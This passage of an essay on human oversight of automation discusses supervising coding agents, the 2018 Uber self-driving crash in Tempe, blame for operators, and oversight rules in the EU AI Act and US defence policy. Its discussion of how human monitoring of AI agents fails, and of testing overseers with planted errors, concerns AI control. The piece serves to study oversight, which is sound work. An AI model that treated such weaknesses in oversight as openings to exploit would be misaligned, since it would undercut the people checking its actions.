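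A second view is that better tools, explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but argue that explanations can mislead people and that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. The ParallelPilot trial partly supports their argument, because a display that greatly improved awareness improved control only a little. The trial does not show that a display designed for checking code would also fail.

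The third view is that well-aligned agents will do what people intend, making vigilant oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that current rules still require oversight, and that training on human preferences is only as good as the humans' judgement. This seems right for now, but a less ambitious option is to have a separate automatic check handle routine approvals while people keep the decisions they are good at. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic pre-checks among their remedies, so the disagreement is partly about how much oversight to automate.

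The evidence for a lasting decline in skill is weaker than the argument makes it seem. Much of it comes from studies of older automation, chatbots and essay writing, or from people's own reports. The falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers concerns attention within one session, not skills lost over months. To show that supervising agents erodes ability, researchers would have to follow developers over time and test them without the agents. If it does, the harm could be considerable, because expertise helps people recover when an agent goes wrong. When work ran into trouble in the 400,000 sessions, people whom the classifier rated as experts in the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.

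Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including recording one's own view before seeing the agent's, reviewing related actions together, rotating people between tasks and regularly working without AI. Researchers have tested few of these with coding agents. Extra steps that make people think also use up the attention they are meant to protect, so a team would do best to save them for rare, high-stakes decisions. Another proposal is to plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them, which is essentially the test that the 1,053 testers faced. A company could do the same with its own developers and code, which would remove that study's main weakness. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could turn such a test into workplace surveillance. A developer who expects her missed errors to appear in a performance review may also start rejecting harmless commands to be safe.

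## Who answers for a failure the operator could not have prevented?

A developer who misses an agent's mistake may get a bad performance review, but a person supervising a self-driving car can face a criminal charge. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the automation and take over in an emergency.

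### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own records.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner picked her up as an unknown object, which the software assumed was standing still |
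| 4.2 to 2.7 | The software switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It called her an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
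| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if the braking it was allowed to use could avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The design therefore relied on the operator in the emergencies that the software could not solve, but in this one the alert sounded only a fifth of a second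 before impact.

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

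An attentive operator would probably have done better. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from Herzberg, with nothing blocking the view. The NTSB calculates that an operator who braked hard within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. That limit looks cautious, because the NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time left, and a car covers less ground while braking than it would at full speed. At the braking rate that police measured, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, which left 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, to notice Herzberg and react.

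This is still not a large margin. Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, although many of their drivers were busy with something else. But the operator did not have to stop the car completely, because slowing it would have given Herzberg more time to get out of its path.

### What the company had taken away

The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the car had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

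About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and a new tablet made this simple enough for the driver to do. The change let Uber run more cars, but it gave the remaining operator another reason to look away from the road and removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone.

Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors reviewing videos caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos. So the company knew that some operators used their phones, but had no good estimate of how many.

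Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, although it had not designed its software to account for them. The operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped out like jaywalkers, and they met real jaywalkers on the road.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. By law, the NTSB explains crashes for safety purposes and does not assign blame.

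Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family after the 2018 self-driving crash, and in 2019 prosecutors from another Arizona county found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Vasquez, the backup driver, was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Shepardson (2023), in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*. An Arizona State Law Journal article, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, adds that the court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

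### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. This preserves the technology's reputation and draws attention away from its designers, managers and regulators.

One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators then misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators had inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also tolerated for weeks the clogging that started the trouble. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish does not deny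 that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the usual account considered nothing else.

Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation-therapy machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer. She thinks this was partly because the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form in the days after a shocking accident, when the nearest person is easy to identify and the engineering is not yet understood.

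The reaction to Tempe fits this pattern. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that charges against the backup driver were possible. Elish finished her article before the final investigation, when it was unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at her phone or at the car's touchscreen. Later evidence makes the case a weaker example, because Vasquez had real control of the car, knew the rule against phones, and would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe if she had followed that rule.

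Complacency partly explains Vasquez's distraction. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB calls long distraction a typical effect of automation that nearly always works. However, she began streaming before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during a long watch. The idea of a moral crumple zone describes who was punished in Tempe better than who was at fault. Vasquez deserved some blame, but she alone received a criminal penalty for a failure that her employer had helped to make likely.

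### Knowledge, ability and time

Since Aristotle, philosophers have generally excused people for what they could not have known or could not control. Supervisors of fast machines also need enough time to act, so they are answerable for a failure only if they had the knowledge, control and time together.

| Person | Could they know? | Could they act? | Did they have time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 technician | No, the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose | Yes, by stopping treatment | Yes, between doses |
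| Three Mile Island operators | Only partly | Partly, since they controlled the pumps but lacked some authority | Yes, hours |
| Liaison officer beside the drone operator | Yes, from the same map | Only by telling her | Usually |
| Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 | No, if interference created the false track | Yes, by aborting | Seconds |
| Vasquez | Yes, if she had been watching | Yes, with the wheel and brakes | About 2.6 seconds if watching, 1 second after she looked up |
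| Uber's managers | Yes, from videos and earlier violations | Yes | Months |

Vasquez does not meet two of the conditions for responsibility if we judge only the final second, because she had only just seen Herzberg and could no longer stop. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. It isn't, but her task was to watch the road, and she had stopped doing that five seconds earlier. People remain responsible for ignorance they bring on themselves, just as a driver who falls asleep can be at fault for setting out exhausted.

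The same reasoning applies to Uber, whose managers had the information, power and time to decide differently when the company removed the second operator in the autumn of 2017. Vasquez's conduct doesn't make them less responsible, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among the people involved.

An operator who watches reliable automation for three years and then handles a failure badly has made no choice comparable to turning on a television show. If her skills have faded because the job gave her no practice, the people who designed the job are the ones who could have known and acted in time.

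### Two rules about human judgment

Lawmakers have tried to secure human control in advance. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires designers to build these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. As appropriate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

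- understand its abilities and limits, and spot when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

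These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as machinery or toys. The Act leaves most rules for road vehicles to separate legislation and exempts military systems.

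Most of Article 14's list concerns knowledge and the ability to act. It doesn't include enough time to act, unless "effectively" implies it. The article sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee, and it doesn't specify what share of failures that person has to catch. Uber's arrangement in Tempe would have met much of the list on paper. Vasquez had at least three weeks of training, which covered the software's limits, and could take over by touching the wheel or the brake. Awareness of over-reliance is also a weak safeguard, for the reasons Bainbridge gave against telling operators to pay more attention.

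US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

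The directive requires designers to provide controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or seek further input. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. That review does not cover some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, when an operator has the least time to veto an action.

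The directive deals more realistically with short deadlines than Article 14 does, because it recognises decisions that people make beforehand. Article 14 gives the person on duty clearer powers during use. Neither sets a minimum standard of performance for the human part of the system, so an official could call a level of judgment "appropriate", or a company could call its oversight "effective", without showing how often operators stop a mistake.

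### Does requiring a person help?

The first argument for requiring a human overseer is that nobody can question or punish software. A named overseer can explain a decision, refuse an improper order and hear an appeal. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* traces the idea to principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Those principles treat oversight as a defence against misuse and unintended uses. A legal requirement also gives the overseer some leverage. If her employer must provide training, authority and support, she can point to the rule when they are missing.

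In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), University of Michigan researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight can then make things worse, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a faulty system that it could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker gets the blame. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, similarly complains that Article 14 relies on oversight without evidence that it works.

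Green wrote about government decisions, such as who receives benefits, but the Tempe crash offers some support for his argument. Uber could defend software that held back the car's brakes by pointing out that a person was there to press the pedal. Arizona also required less of companies when a person was present. A 2018 order required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that they met certain conditions. The NTSB notes that Uber did not have to file this declaration because its cars carried an operator.

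However, taking the operator out of that car would not have saved Herzberg. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. It also installed a camera that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. These changes increased both human oversight and automation. Green's objection, which is strongest when a person replaces another safeguard, is much weaker when the person is added to safeguards that work without her.

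He would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that case. This puts the burden of proof on the agency before an accident rather than on the operator after one. It would take time and money, and an agency might design a test that is easy to pass. Even so, it seems fairer to put the burden on the agency, since it chooses the system and the operator usually doesn't.

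### Testing the job before judging the person

Such evidence would have to come from people who do the work. Uber's closed course was a good start, but trainees knew a dummy was likely to appear. In a more useful test, trained operators would supervise reliable automation in a simulator for a normal shift, and testers would then stage a failure without warning. The testers would record when each operator noticed the failure, what she thought was happening and whether she acted in time.

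The results would help determine blame. A court would have good reason to ask why an operator failed to stop the car if nearly all attentive operators stopped it in the test. If half of them failed, it would be hard to call the next failure negligent, and the company could no longer present the operator as a safeguard. Testers should also count how many operators looked away, since people may often fail at a job that requires perfect attention.

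Small tests can mislead in the company's favour. If 20 operators all stopped the car, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 operators with no failures. A company with a few dozen operators can't run that test alone, but several companies with similar cars could pool their results.
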